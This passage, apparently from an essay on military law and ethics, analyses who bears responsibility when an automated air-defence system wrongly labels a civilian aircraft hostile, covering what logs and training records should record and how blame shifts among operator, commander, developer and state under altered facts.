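A useful log would preserve both the data the system had and what was on the operator's screen. In the example, the system had received the civilian code, but the operator would have seen it only after opening the panel. The log should record when the label appeared, what the operator opened, which other alarms and calls needed the operator's attention, and which mode and software version were in use. Even with these details, the log can't show what the operator understood.

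Training records should include the faults an operator practised handling, the operator's score, the software version and the date of the last test. Investigators need access to the same information about the commander and the weapon's approval, and the power to question the developer. The Gettysburg investigation showed that armed forces can look beyond the person at the console when they want to. Bo adopts Jonathan Kwik's term "forced errors" for human errors that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. An investigator who finds one should look for the faults that led to it.

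### The same ten seconds with different facts

Responsibility depends heavily on what happened before the countdown, as two changes to the example show. The table is a judgement about where responsibility should lie, not a prediction of verdicts.

| | Original case | Developer knew of a defect but did not tell the crew | Operator never took the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Possibly negligent, where the law punishes negligence | Much less responsible, unless other evidence was obvious | Less responsible if superiors cancelled it, more if the operator avoided it |
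| Commander | Responsible for the choice of mode and for an honest inquiry | No more responsible, unless told of the defect | Responsible for putting an unqualified person on watch |
| Developer and reviewers | Must justify the ten-second limit | Mainly responsible, if they withheld the warning | Little change |
| State | The attack is its act | The same, with a weaker claim to have taken precautions | The same, with a weaker claim to have taken precautions |

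Suppose first that an update had made the system label one in 50 passenger aircraft on this route "hostile", and that the developer knew but kept quiet to avoid losing a contract. The operator had good reason to think the label far more reliable than it was, and so was less negligent in leaving the panel closed. If the panel had also shown false data, the operator would bear almost no blame.

If the developer had warned the commander, who then kept the warning from the crew, the commander's position would be much worse. With 25 passenger aircraft a day and independent errors, the chance of at least one false "hostile" label is about 40% in a day and 97% in a week. An ICC chamber has held that a person must foresee a consequence as close to certain. A commander who left automatic mode on for a week would have known that false labels were nearly certain, but not that the operator would miss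 one. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the commander intended civilians to be the object of the attack, so the commander might not be convicted of that crime.

Suppose instead that the defect was absent but the operator had never taken the course. If the commander cancelled it to fill a gap in the watch rota, the commander put someone on watch who might not know that the panel existed. Signing a false training record would make this worse, because it would also deceive anyone who relied on the crew's readiness. The operator would carry little blame for failing to use a skill that nobody had taught them, particularly if they had reported the missing course and been ordered to stand watch anyway.

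The judgement would change if the operator had skipped the course and lied about it. Although they would still have had only ten seconds to stop the missile, they could have admitted in the weeks before that they were not qualified.
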